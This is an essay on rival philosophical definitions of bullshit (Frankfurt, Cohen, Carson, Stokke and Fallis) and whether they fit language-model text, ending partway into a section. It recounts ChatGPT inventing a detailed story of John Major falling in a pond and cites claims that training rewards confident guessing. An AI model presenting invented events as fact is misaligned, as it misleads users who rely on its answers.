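# Rival philosophical analyses of bullshit and whether they apply to machine-generated text

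## What the analyses try to explain, and why language models test them

Bullshit is a term of abuse that philosophers also use as a technical term for speech or writing whose connection to truth is faulty in some way other than lying. The literature starts from Harry Frankfurt's *On bullshit* (1988), first printed in 1986, which traces the fault to a speaker who does not care whether what he says is true and hides this. Later philosophers have instead traced it to a lack of interest in answering the question at hand, carelessness about evidence, or flaws in the text itself. For most of that time, everyone in the debate could assume that a person had produced the text. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, commentators began to apply the word to machine-written text.

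In October 2023 the philosopher Sarah Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the British prime minister from 1990 to 1997, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT placed the fall in the summer of 1992, at a garden party or similar event, where Major stepped too close to an edge probably hidden by foliage (Fisher 2024). In this account, he came up soaked and smiling, photographers caught the moment, and the public liked him better for it. The answer reads smoothly, and its details are the kind a reader would expect. A month later the same prompt produced a reply that no record of such an incident exists, though other users could apparently still get false versions.

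If the October answer was bullshit, the fault could lie in how the machine produced it or in what it says. Suppose that Major really did fall into a pond in 1992, as the answer describes, but nobody wrote it down. The answer would then be true by luck. Anyone who objected to it because it was false would lose that objection, but an objection to how it was produced would remain. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is wrong only in how somebody made it.

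### Lies, mistakes and nonsense

A human author who wrote the same paragraph could have gone wrong in several ways. She would be lying if she believed that Major never fell into a pond and wrote the paragraph to make her reader believe he did. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this as the traditional definition of lying. A lie in this sense can turn out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade is there.

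She makes an honest mistake if she read the story in a newspaper and believed it. Nonsense is a fault of meaning. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova, 2024) gives the example of saying that the angles of a triangle add up to the colour red. The pond story has no such fault.

Suppose instead that she half remembers something about a politician and a pond, fills in the rest because the others at dinner are listening, and never asks herself whether any of it happened. She has no belief about whether the story is true, so she is neither lying nor mistaken. Frankfurt had this kind of case in mind, but the boundaries of bullshit are disputed. Cova holds that some lies are bullshit too, and one well-known analysis treats bullshit as a kind of nonsense.

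### The product and the activity

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives that analysis in *Deeper into Bullshit*. Cohen recounts that he first drafted counterexamples to Frankfurt, drawn from academic writing, and then realised that he and Frankfurt were studying different things. The Oxford English Dictionary had already distinguished the two in its entry for the noun, which gives "nonsense, rubbish" as one sense and "trivial or insincere talk or writing" as another.

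Cohen treats "insincere" as the key word in the second definition. Whether talk is insincere depends on the speaker, so in this sense a statement is bullshit because somebody was bullshitting when he made it. In the sense of "nonsense, rubbish", a statement is bullshit because of the words themselves, and people can produce it in almost any state of mind. Cohen compares this sense to falsehood. We explain what a liar is by saying that he aims at falsehood, not the other way round, and Cohen thinks we can explain what a bullshitter is by starting from bullshit in the same way.

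It therefore helps to use *bullshit* for the product, a statement or text, and *bullshitting* for the activity of producing it. Either can occur without the other. Someone who cares about the truth may read an empty sentence, believe it and repeat it in good faith. On Cohen's view she has uttered bullshit, but he sees no reason to say that she was bullshitting. Someone else may try to produce bullshit and accidentally say something sensible. Cohen observes that Frankfurt's view rules out both cases, because on that view a statement is bullshit if and only if it was produced by bullshitting.

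Cova builds on this contrast to separate two families of analysis. A **process-based account** identifies bullshit by how it was produced, usually by the producer's state of mind. An **output-based account** identifies it by features of the text, whatever produced it. To judge the pond story, someone with a process-based account has to find out what happened inside ChatGPT, while someone with an output-based account can read the story and look up the incident. In *Output first*, a talk about bullshit and language models, Wyatt describes a similar case in which ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth. A Google search shows that none of the articles exists, but not what attitudes ChatGPT has, if any.

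A philosopher can also hold one account of each kind. Cova defines bullshit by the text but bullshitting by the speaker's concerns. Fisher analyses only the activity, and leaves open whether it always results in bullshit. Two definitions that look like rivals may therefore define different things, so it helps to check whether each one defines bullshit or bullshitting before counting an example against it.

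### Attitude, intention and assertion

Process-based accounts nearly always mention an **attitude**, which in philosophy means a mental state directed at something, rather than a manner or a mood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of a belief that the earth moves, which is about the earth. Different attitudes can have the same object. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Someone else might doubt or fear the same thing.

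**Intention** is the attitude most closely tied to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three forms of it, as when someone intends to finish an article by the end of the month, types in order to write its first sentence, or types the words intentionally rather than by accident. The second form, here the aim with which somebody speaks, matters most for bullshit. The woman at the dinner table talks to keep everyone's attention. Frankfurt's definition depends on whether she also means to pass for someone who knows what happened.

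An **assertion** is the act of claiming that something is the case. People normally use "There is beer in the fridge" to make an assertion, "Is there a beer in the fridge?" to ask a question, and "Put a beer in the fridge!" to give an order. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, which also distinguishes the act from the sentence. Someone who says that there will be umbrella salesmen in the street if it is raining utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is.

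Philosophers often say that a person who asserts something presents it as true. This works as a working definition, but it is loose. A guess also presents its content as true, in some sense, and so does an outdated label on a bottle, which still describes the contents even though nobody vouches for the description any longer. The pond story has the form of an assertion, since it consists of indicative sentences given in reply to a question, but it could be more like the label than like a statement someone vouches for.

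### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose internal settings come from training. Engineers first have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous body of text, adjusting the settings so that the real continuation becomes more probable. To write, the software feeds the function the text so far, picks one of the probable next tokens with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then train the model further, using comparisons of its answers by people or other models to make the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. Wyatt quotes OpenAI researchers who argued in 2025 that models produce "hallucinations", confident answers that are not true, because standard training and evaluation reward guessing over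 admitting uncertainty.

By late 2026, the leading models often do much more before an answer appears. A model may first generate a long stretch of working text, with trial answers, objections and corrections, before the reply that the user reads. It can also write a search query in a fixed format. The surrounding software then runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model is continuing. The model can run code, open documents or consult a database in the same way. Given Fisher's question, such a system might search, find no report of a pond and reply accordingly, or it might answer immediately. "How the text was produced" could therefore refer to the word-by-word prediction, the training that shaped it, or a search run just before the reply, and anyone giving a process-based account of machine text has to specify which of these counts.

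### What every analysis has to answer

When a human speaker produces bullshit, it is hard to tell whether the speaker's state of mind or the text itself makes it bullshit, because the two nearly always occur together. Language models produce fluent, relevant, checkable text, but it is disputed whether there is any mind behind it. Fisher points out that the earlier definitions all took the bullshitter's mental states for granted, since until very recently nobody had reason to ask whether a mindless machine could bullshit. Psychologists, however, had been using machine-made examples for some years. Cova notes that an influential 2015 study by Pennycook and colleagues tested people's responses to "pseudo-profound bullshit" with sentences assembled at random by simple programs, one of which was called the New Age Bullshit Generator. If those sentences were bullshit, it was not because of any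 speaker's indifference. A defender of a process-based account can reply that the psychologists were using the word loosely, or in Cohen's other sense. Either reply has drawbacks, and three questions help to show what they are for each analysis.

The analyses differ on what state of mind the producer of bullshit must have. Frankfurt requires indifference to truth and an intention to conceal that indifference, while an output-based account requires no mental state. Frankfurt also asks whether the right state of mind could make any utterance bullshit, or whether the words must have certain characteristics too. The more an analysis requires of the producer's mind, the more a person has to claim about a language model to apply it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study that sets out to measure models' indifference to truth, explicitly treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's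 full sense.

"Indifference to truth" could mean an attitude of not caring, held by something that could care, or it could also cover the mere absence of caring. A guest who does not mind whether she gets tea or coffee has the attitude. A teapot only lacks a preference, because it cannot mind anything. *The Polite Liar* (2025) comes close to the broader reading. It too starts from Frankfurt, but it takes him to be describing a mode of production, which any process exhibits if it generates assertions and is rewarded for sounding convincing regardless of accuracy. It calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter". Frankfurt's essay has therefore supported both a reading on which the machine is a full agent and one on which no agent is needed. The difficulty with the broader reading is that teapots do not bullshit, so if the mere absence of caring is enough, something other than the state of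 the producer has to exclude them.

*Must the output be an assertion, or at least mean something?* Some requirement of this kind seems necessary even for people. Wyatt remarks that anyone who asks a question is indifferent to its truth value, because a question has none, and nobody would call the question bullshit for that reason. Requiring an assertion would exclude both questions and teapots. It might also exclude the pond story, since on the standard view, as Fisher explains, a speaker says something only if she has the right kind of intentions. Machine-generated text can more easily meet a requirement that it only have meaning. The sentences about Major are ordinary English, and a reader can work out what must have happened in 1992 if they are true. But even this requirement may be too strong, because Cova thinks the most typical bullshit is probably statements that seem at first to say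 something interesting but have no meaning at all.

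## Frankfurt's account and Carson's counterexamples

Frankfurt reaches his definition of bullshit by correcting the philosopher Max Black's definition of *humbug*, a word Frankfurt treats as equivalent to *bullshit* except that it is more polite. Black defined humbug as deceptively misrepresenting one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes, "short of lying, especially by pretentious word or deed". Frankfurt agrees that a bullshitter misrepresents himself and stops short of lying, but he thinks Black explains both points wrongly. People often bullshit to look impressive, but Frankfurt considers that a motive rather than part of what bullshit is, so he drops pretentiousness from the definition.

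### From humbug to bullshit

Black's definition makes humbug, like lying, depend partly on the speaker's state of mind. Frankfurt shows how someone can misrepresent his own mind without lying about it. Suppose a man says falsely that he has twenty dollars in his pocket. If the lie works, his listener wrongly believes both that he has the money and that he thinks he has it. He lied only about the money, because he made no statement about his beliefs, but he gave her good grounds for drawing a conclusion about them. Frankfurt takes Black to mean that humbug aims mainly to give a false impression of what is going on in the speaker's mind.

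A Fourth of July orator fits the description. He speaks grandly about "our great and blessed country" and its Founding Fathers, who under divine guidance gave mankind a new beginning. He would be lying if he wanted his audience to believe things about American history that he thought false, but he does not really care what they believe about the Founding Fathers or about God's part in the country's history. He wants them to see him as a patriot with deep feelings about the nation's origins and mission.

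To show what Black's definition misses, Frankfurt uses an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew him in Cambridge in the 1930s, had just had her tonsils out, and she told him that she felt "just like a dog that has been run over". Wittgenstein, disgusted, replied that she did not know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt doubts that it happened quite this way, but he takes the story at face value. Pascal's description was more specific than anything she knew, and, as Wittgenstein heard it, she offered it without asking herself whether it was accurate. She was not lying, since she did feel bad, and she had not made a careless mistake, since she was not even trying to get things right. Frankfurt calls this indifference to how things really are the essence of bullshit.

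### What the bullshitter hides

On Frankfurt's account, indifference to truth is not sufficient for bullshit, because the bullshitter must also misrepresent "what he is up to". In a bull session, people try out opinions about religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound. A concern with truth hardly constrains them, but everybody present understands this, so nobody is bullshitting. The bullshitter, like the liar, presents himself as trying to communicate the truth. The liar hides his attempt to lead listeners away from the truth, whereas the bullshitter hides that he intends neither to report it nor to conceal it, because whether his statements are true is of no central interest to him.

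Frankfurt distinguishes bullshitting from lying most exactly in terms of reasons. For most people, the falsity of a statement is a reason not to make it, though often a weak one. For the rare kind of liar St Augustine described, who lies for the love of it, falsity is a reason in favour. For the bullshitter, it is not a reason either way. The bullshitter is also less constrained than the liar. A liar has to insert a particular falsehood among truths that might expose it, so he has to keep those truths in mind, whereas a bullshitter can make up the context as well.

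A bullshitter's statements may therefore be true. The orator's country may really be great, and Pascal may by chance have felt as the dog did. Frankfurt also allows that a bullshitter will sometimes look at the facts, but only where they affect whether he gets away with what he says. Frankfurt gives this exception half a sentence in the essay, but much of the later dispute is about how far it extends.

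The essay has no numbered definition. Four conditions recur in it, however, and together they describe the pure case. A speaker is bullshitting when:

1. he does not care whether what he says is true;
2. he does not care what his audience comes to believe about the topic;
3. he intends to deceive them about what he is doing;
4. he is not lying.

Pascal and the orator support different conditions on this list. Kenyon and Saul, in *Bald-Faced Bullshit and Authoritarian Political Speech*, point out that Frankfurt's case against the orator rests on his indifference to what his audience thinks, which is different from indifference to truth. Many Americans believe every word of such speeches, and the orator could be one of them. Pascal, by contrast, is indifferent to truth, at least as Wittgenstein heard her, but nothing in the story suggests that she was hiding it. *The Wrong of Bullshit* (2023)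 presses this point. Frankfurt allows that she may have been mindlessly repeating somebody else's phrase, and a person who does that is hardly aware of her indifference, let alone using it to deceive.

The condition about the audience's beliefs is the weakest of the four. Kenyon and Saul's paradigm of a bullshitter is the used-car salesman who will say anything to make a sale. He may want the customer to believe that the brakes are new without caring whether they are. If a bullshitter had to be indifferent to what his audience believes, the salesman would not be one. Frankfurt writes only that a bullshitter *may* have no intention of deceiving people about the facts, so this condition is better treated as a description of the orator than as a requirement for all bullshitters.

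### Bullshitters who lie

Frankfurt later accepted that a lie can also be bullshit. In a 2002 reply to Cohen, he gave the example of advertisers, who in his view generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, so their claims are bullshit. An advertiser who also happens to know something damaging about the product and says the opposite is lying as well. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, explain that this is consistent because someone can know that a claim is false and still not care whether it is.

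They extend the orator's speech to give a clear case of someone lying and bullshitting at once. This time she tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, although her thorough research into his life has firmly convinced her that it is false. She is lying because she asserts something she believes to be false, and she is also bullshitting because she tells the story only to look patriotic and does not care whether anyone believes it. *Bullshit Assertion* (Kotzee 2019) gives another example, in which a visitor to an art gallery compares an installation to the Eskimos' hundred words for snow. He knows that they do not have a hundred words for snow, but he wants his hosts to think he is cultured.

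According to *The Wrong of Bullshit*, Frankfurt redefined bullshit in 2006 as being indifferent to the truth of one's assertions, hiding that indifference, and doing so to manipulate other people. This version omits the exclusion of lies and the indifference to the audience's beliefs. It adds the aim of manipulation, which makes the account fit Pascal less well, since she at most wanted to sound lively.

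If some lies count as bullshit, it is hard to say why most do not. Stokke and Fallis compare two liars. Jerry would rather stay at home and watch television than have dinner at Ben's, so he tells Ben that he is having dinner with his mother. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella, so she tells him that it always rains in Chicago at this time of year, although she believes the opposite. Neither is one of Augustine's lovers of falsehood, since each lies to get something else. If that is enough to count as indifference to truth, then Jerry, Louise and nearly every other liar are bullshitters, and Frankfurt would have discovered a feature of ordinary lying rather than a separate kind of speech. Some philosophers accept this result, but Stokke and Fallis look for a sense of indifference that would include Louise and exclude Jerry.

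### What "indifferent" can mean

Their suggestion is that a bullshitter's reasons for speaking do not depend on what he believes about the truth of his words. Suppose that a speaker says *p*. He is not guided by the truth if both of these conditionals hold:

- if he believed that *p* was true, he would say *p* for reasons R;
- if he believed that *p* was false, he would say *p* for the same reasons R.

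The orator meets both conditions, since she would tell the cherry-tree story to look patriotic whatever she believed about it. Louise arguably meets them too, because she would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella whether or not she believed what she said. Jerry does not, since if he really were having dinner with his mother, he would tell Ben so because it was true, not to get out of the invitation. Stokke and Fallis offer this test as a possibility to explore, and they raise a difficulty with it. If Louise believed that it always rained in Chicago, perhaps she too would say so because it was true and simply be pleased about the sale. Whether she meets the conditions therefore depends on what we assume about her motives.

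Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, also distinguishes local indifference, which concerns one subject, from global indifference, which runs through all of a person's thinking. In his example, Edwina chooses the words and images for a television advertisement for an untested weight-loss pill and has never wondered whether the pill is safe. Her indifference is local, since she may care a great deal about the history of Dutch football and has worked hard to find out what viewers will believe. Frankfurt's warning that habitual bullshitting may destroy a person's ability to attend to facts applies to people whose indifference has become global. Reitsma thinks such people are much rarer than bullshitters, so global indifference cannot be what makes someone a bullshitter.

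Reitsma also proposes, more radically, to drop indifference from the definition of ordinary bullshitting. He reads Frankfurt's essay as saying that the liar deceives by what he states and the bullshitter by what he insinuates. Edwina's colleague Ed knows that nobody has shown the pill to be safe and would presumably not give it to his own children, so he is not indifferent to the truth about it. But he helps to make an advertisement that insinuates it is safe, and Reitsma counts this as bullshit. He adds that Frankfurt contradicts himself by making indifference essential while also writing that producing bullshit "requires no such conviction" about the truth as the liar has, which leaves room for a bullshitter who does have one.

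The charge of contradiction seems too quick. A speaker can have a belief about a claim without caring whether it is true, as the case of the lying advertiser shows. For the same reason, Ed is a less clear counterexample than he looks. He cares whether the pill is safe when he thinks about his children, but he would presumably make the same suggestions in the advertisement if he believed it was safe. By Stokke and Fallis's test, he is not guided by the truth when he writes the advertisement.

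Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, distinguishes a speaker's indifference to the truth of what she strictly says from indifference to the truth of anything she conveys. In his example, adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice, Ann asks whether Smith has a girlfriend. Bea has no idea but wants to seem well informed, so she replies that he has been visiting New York a lot lately. She knows this is true, but she does not care whether what it suggests is true.

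Kenyon and Saul hold that a bullshitter lacks concern for the audience as people who are seeking the truth. This makes sense of Frankfurt's remarks about the orator, who treats his listeners as admirers to win and not as people who might want to know about the Founding Fathers. In *On bullshit and lies*, Zubia Landa (2025) holds instead that a bullshitter is indifferent to his responsibility for what he says. On her account, this responsibility is why speakers normally care about truth. A liar has to take it on, but a bullshitter can often escape it because the setting, the wording or his social position leads people to tolerate him. A speaker may be indifferent in one of these senses and not in another, so anyone offering a counterexample to Frankfurt has to specify which sense it excludes.

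### Carson's politician and exam student

The philosopher Thomas Carson offers counterexamples to Frankfurt's account in a 2010 book and a 2016 article. He denies that bullshit requires an intention to deceive, that it always falls short of lying, and that its essence is a lack of concern with the truth of what one says. Frankfurt came to accept that some bullshitters lie, so of these points the two disagree only on the first and third.

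In Carson's best-known case, which Cova quotes at length, someone asks a politician whether she would be willing to nominate US Supreme Court justices who support *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion and that the Court overruled in 2022. She opposes abortion but does not want to lose voters who support abortion rights. She replies, without answering the question, that many things matter in choosing a judge, that the Court is a venerable institution and a pillar of democracy, and that she would choose someone with an outstanding legal mind who follows the Constitution as written.

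She appears to be bullshitting, yet she cares whether her statements are true, because she does not want to be caught saying something false on television. The falsity of a sentence is a reason for her not to say it, and Frankfurt's bullshitter has no such reason. Stokke and Fallis's test gives the same result, since she would not say these things if she believed them to be false. She also cares what her audience believes about the topic, because her seat may depend on what voters think of her nominees.

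The case also affects Frankfurt's condition about deceit, though less directly. The politician misrepresents what she is doing, since she pretends to answer a question that she is dodging. But Frankfurt's bullshitter hides that the truth of his statements is of no central interest to him, and she has no such indifference to hide. To cover her, the condition would have to be loosened to require only that a bullshitter hide *something* about his purpose in speaking.

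Kotzee describes Carson's other main case, in which a student who does not know how to answer an exam question writes carefully about related matters and tries to give the impression that he is answering. The student checks every sentence and says only things he believes to be true. He differs from the more familiar unprepared student, who fits Frankfurt's account well because he fills pages with half-remembered technical terms without checking whether what he writes is true.

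The student is in one respect a cleaner counterexample than the politician. He has no interest in what the examiner believes about the subject, tells no lies, and tries to hide what he is doing. He differs from the orator only in caring whether his statements are true. If he is bullshitting, then bullshitting does not require indifference to the truth of what one says.

In both cases the speaker is trying to pass off an evasion as an answer, so neither supports Carson's claim that bullshit requires no intention to deceive. A small change to the second case would make it support the claim. Suppose the student knows that the examiner will see through his essay, but writes it anyway because a blank page would certainly earn nothing. He no longer expects or intends to fool anyone, but the essay is the same, and it would be odd to say that it had stopped being bullshit. The table compares the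 cases with Frankfurt's conditions.

| Speaker | Cares whether the statements are true? | Cares what the audience believes about the topic? | Tries to hide what he or she is doing? | Lies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of July orator | No | No | Yes | No |
| Orator with the cherry-tree story | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Politician | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Careful exam student | Yes | No | Yes | No |
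| Exam student who expects to fool nobody | Yes | No | No | No |

Kenyon and Saul add a real example of bullshit without concealment. In June 2019 Boris Johnson, then campaigning to become British prime minister, told an interviewer that he relaxed by making model buses out of old wooden crates and painting happy passengers on them. He seemed to be making it up, and he did not seem to mind whether anyone believed him. Kenyon and Saul call such talk bald-faced bullshit. A defender of Frankfurt cannot treat it as a bull session, in which everybody has agreed to suspend the usual expectations, because people are supposed to tell the truth in a political interview.

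*The Wrong of Bullshit* raises a more theoretical objection to the same condition. Frankfurt fears that years of bullshitting destroy a person's habit of attending to the facts. If they do, an experienced bullshitter may no longer know that he is indifferent to the truth. He cannot hide an indifference he is unaware of, so by Frankfurt's definition he is no longer bullshitting. But a man could lose track of the facts about trade or medicine and still know that he never checks them. The objection applies only to someone who is also unaware of his own habits, and Frankfurt does not claim that this usually happens.

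### Replies on Frankfurt's behalf

According to Cova, the linguist Jörg Meibauer rejects the counterexamples, arguing that the politician and the student are not indifferent to the truth and so are not bullshitting. This is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the politician's answer is plainly bullshit, because it relies on the condition in dispute. Briciu observes that philosophers in this debate have treated intuitive judgements about cases as their data, and that Carson and Meibauer have different intuitions here. If people disagree about the data, fitting the data cannot decide between two definitions, and Briciu suggests comparing what else each one explains. His own account excludes evasive answers.

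Frankfurt gives Meibauer some support in his opening pages, where he warns that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions for bullshit will be somewhat arbitrary because people use the word so loosely. Meibauer's reply then amounts to reserving the word for one phenomenon and finding another name for evasion. This has a drawback, because Frankfurt also writes that advertising, public relations and politics contain some of the least disputable examples of bullshit, and that the people who produce it work tirelessly to get every word right. Some of that work surely goes into avoiding statements that an opponent could prove false. The more carefully a political speechwriter avoids them, the less she resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter.

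Another defence is that the politician is indeed bullshitting, but her indifference lies in what she implies. Kotzee attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Jonathan Webber, who holds that a speaker can bullshit by implication while everything he states is true. In Webber's example, Jeremy Paxman asked the politician Michael Howard twelve times in a BBC interview whether he had threatened to overrule the head of the prison service. At one point Howard replied that he had not overruled him, which was true but did not answer the question. Webber thinks Howard was trying to suggest that he had acted properly without asserting anything false.

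This defence works for Bea, who neither knows nor cares whether Smith has a girlfriend. But Howard presumably knew whether he had made a threat, and Carson's politician knows whom she would refuse to nominate. A speaker who implies something he believes is false, and wants people to accept it, has the same aim as an ordinary liar. The defence is stronger if it borrows Stokke and Fallis's test. Perhaps the politician would have hinted that she had an open mind, to keep votes, whatever her real intentions were. She would then be indifferent to whether the hint was true, even though she knew it was false.

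Even so, the defence works only if the politician hints at something definite. Cova considers the same defence for other cases, and doubts that speakers always imply a precise claim beyond a general impression. The politician's speech may leave viewers with only a vague sense that she is judicious and respects the Court. If so, she has implied nothing that could be true or false, and so there is no implied claim whose truth she could be indifferent to.

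### Truth for its own sake

A defender of Frankfurt might instead reply that the politician cares about truth only as a way of staying out of trouble, and would not mind saying false things if nobody would notice. Frankfurt's half-sentence about getting away with things already allows a bullshitter to attend to facts to avoid being caught. Read generously, it covers both of Carson's speakers. On that reading, a bullshitter does not care about truth for its own sake.

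Cova tests the amended definition with people who care about truth only as a means and are clearly not bullshitting. One is a student who gives correct answers in an exam but cares more about the grade than about whether the answers are true. Another is a scientist who desperately wants a Nobel Prize and values the recognition more than the truth. He knows he will win only if his theories are true, so he examines his evidence scrupulously and revises his theories until they fit it. By the amended definition, he bullshits whenever he presents his results to colleagues, which Cova reasonably finds very strange.

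A defender could try to restore the condition about deceit. Everybody knows that students want good grades, so the student is hiding nothing. This helps less with the scientist if he tells every audience that he has only ever been motivated by love of truth. He then meets both requirements, because he lacks concern for truth in itself and hides this, but his theory is as sound as before and his report of it is as accurate. His claims about his results are therefore not bullshit, though he may be bullshitting about himself.

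The amendment also erases Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting. As Kenyon and Saul remark, a criminal who lies in the witness box fundamentally cares about staying out of prison, not about the truth. Hardly anyone lies out of opposition to truth as such. If caring about truth only as a means makes someone a bullshitter, then the only liars who are not bullshitters are those Augustine described, who lie for the pleasure of it. Cova notes that such liars are far from typical.

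Stokke and Fallis's test avoids part of this trouble. The scientist would not present his theory if he believed it to be false, so he is guided by the truth, whatever he hopes to gain. The same holds for the student who wants a good grade, if he believes his answers. But Cova mentions a variant in which a creationist student gives the answer his biology teacher expects, though he doesn't believe it. He would write the same answer for the same grade if he did believe it, so by the test he is not guided by the truth. Yet it still seems strange to call his answer bullshit. One might say that in an exam he is only reporting what the course taught. The case would then not count against the test, but Carson's exam student may not be asserting anything about his subject either.

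Attempts to preserve the indifference condition therefore leave Frankfurt's defenders with a dilemma. If any interest in truth is enough to clear a speaker of bullshitting, Carson's evasive speakers are not bullshitters. If only an interest in truth for its own sake is enough, the conscientious scientist counts as one. There may be an intermediate kind of concern that the scientist has and the politician lacks, plausibly a wish for the audience to learn the answer to the question being addressed. Carson does not develop this or any other replacement for the conditions he removes from Frankfurt's definition. His cases therefore show that some careful speakers are bullshitting, but not what they have in common with careless bullshitters.

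### What the producer needs

On Frankfurt's account, a producer can bullshit only when taking part in an activity where truth matters. *The Wrong of Bullshit* describes this as a precondition of his account, which requires that other people reasonably take the speaker to be asserting the truth. It would be a mistake to accuse the novelist Stephen King of bullshitting, because he writes fiction. Whether the precondition is met depends on the setting and the audience as well as the producer.

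To be indifferent to truth, a producer must have a purpose in speaking and must pick out or make up whatever serves that purpose, without counting falsity for or against a statement. Producing statements that have no reliable connection with the facts is not enough. Stokke and Fallis's version presupposes a similar mind, since their conditionals apply straightforwardly only to something that has beliefs and acts for reasons.

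The orator does not care what his audience believes about history, but he cares a great deal what they believe about him. To resemble him, a producer of text would need some idea of its audience and an impression it wanted to make on them. This requirement matters less if the condition only describes the orator, but in 2006 Frankfurt added that bullshitters aim to manipulate people, which extends the requirement to all of them.

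Hiding one's indifference to the truth is the most demanding condition. The producer must be at least dimly aware that it does not care whether its statements are true, understand that its audience assumes it does care, and intend them to keep assuming so. Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who apply Frankfurt's account to chatbots, separate this condition from the rest by calling bullshit "hard" when the speaker intends to mislead people about his agenda and "soft" when he does not. The condition that bullshit not be a lie requires no such awareness or intention, since a producer with no beliefs cannot lie. Frankfurt's later concession also makes that condition unnecessary.

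The speakers in Carson's examples do at least as much thinking as Frankfurt's, so removing conditions that refer to the producer's mind does not clearly make it easier for a machine to qualify. The politician has to understand the question, know which answer would lose her votes, and tell true sentences from false ones well enough to use only true ones. ChatGPT's story about John Major differs from both her speech and the careful student's essay because it answers Fisher's question directly, with a date, a garden party and a pond.

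## Stokke and Fallis: indifference toward inquiry

Carson's politician cares whether each of her sentences is true and Frankfurt's orator does not, but neither is trying to help the audience find anything out. In 2017 Stokke and Fallis based a definition of bullshit on this similarity. They agree with Frankfurt that a bullshitter lacks some kind of concern with truth, but they define that lack as indifference toward inquiry, the joint project of finding out how things are. On their view, a speaker can be indifferent toward inquiry even while checking that each of her statements is true.

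### Conversation as a search through possibilities

The model of conversation behind the definition draws on work by Robert Stalnaker and Craige Roberts. People in a conversation share a **common ground**, the information they all accept for the purposes of the conversation. Each true addition brings them closer to knowing what the world is like by ruling out some of the ways it might have been. As Briciu explains the model, the ideal end point is a common ground that rules out every possibility except the actual world. No conversation gets that far, so speakers pursue smaller inquiries, such as when the bus leaves or how cold it is outside. Each of these is a **question under discussion**, whether someone asked it aloud or everyone took it up tacitly.

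Formally, a question divides the possibilities that are still open into groups. Two possibilities go in the same group if the question has the same answer in both, and every open possibility goes in exactly one group. Each group is therefore a possible answer, and accepting one means rejecting the rest.

In a television interview, for example, Jeremy Paxman kept asking Michael Howard whether he had threatened to overrule the head of the prison service. At one point Howard replied that he had not overruled him. If we consider only whether Howard made the threat and whether he overruled him, there are four possibilities.

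| Possibility | Did Howard threaten to overrule him? | Did Howard overrule him? | Still open after "I did not threaten to"? | Still open after "I did not overrule him"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The answer to Paxman's question is yes in A and B, and no in C and D. If Howard had denied making the threat and Paxman had accepted the denial, A and B would have been ruled out and the question would have been answered. Howard's actual reply ruled out A and C, leaving B, where the answer is yes, and D, where it is no. He ruled out as many possibilities as a denial would have, so in one sense he was just as informative, but he left Paxman's question as open as before.

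A false answer does more damage. If B is how things really were, a denial would have closed the question by ruling out the actual world, and any further questions would only have distinguished among false possibilities.

People can accept something into the common ground without believing it. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Lying and Insincerity*, Stokke's 2018 book makes acceptance the attitude that matters here because he wants to account for lies that fool nobody. In *The Godfather*, for example, a witness tells a court that he never knew any godfather, although he has already stated in writing that he did. He does not expect anyone to believe him, but he wants the court to proceed as if his claim were true, which requires only that the court accept it.

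### The 2017 definition

Let *q* be the question under discussion and *p* what the speaker puts forward. On the definition that Cova and Briciu both quote, she is bullshitting relative to *q* if and only if:

1. she contributes *p* as an answer to *q*;
2. she is not concerned that *p* be an answer that her evidence suggests is true;
3. nor is she concerned that *p* be an answer that her evidence suggests is false.

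An honest speaker fails the second condition because she wants to give an answer that her evidence supports. The third excludes people like the children in one of Stokke and Fallis's examples, who send a stranger the wrong way to the library for fun and so need their answer to be false. None of the conditions requires deceit, so someone who expects to fool nobody can still be bullshitting, like the exam student whose examiner will see through him, or Boris Johnson talking about his model buses.

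Howard's reply shows why the definition is relative to a question. If Paxman had asked whether Howard overruled the man, the same words would have been a straightforward answer that Howard had reason to think true. But they did not answer the question Paxman asked, and Howard did not care that they didn't. This is how Stokke and Fallis accommodate Carson's evasive speakers, who can be bullshitting even when they care about saying only true things, because they do not care about answering the question truly.

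For this to work, "contributes *p* as an answer" has to mean something like offering *p* in the role of an answer. In the technical sense, an answer has to eliminate at least one of the rival groups. Howard's reply eliminates neither, so on that reading the first condition would exclude the cases that motivated the definition.

"Indifference toward inquiry" is also a slightly misleading name for what evaders do. Howard seems to have cared a great deal about Paxman's inquiry and wanted it to make no progress. In an earlier solo paper, which Briciu quotes, Fallis defined a bullshitter as someone who does not care whether inquiry gets closer to the truth, gets further from it or stays in the same place. That definition excludes Howard, who wanted the inquiry to stay in the same place. The 2017 definition includes him because it names only two concerns that a bullshitter must lack, and wanting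 a question to remain open is neither of them.

### Why the definition mentions evidence

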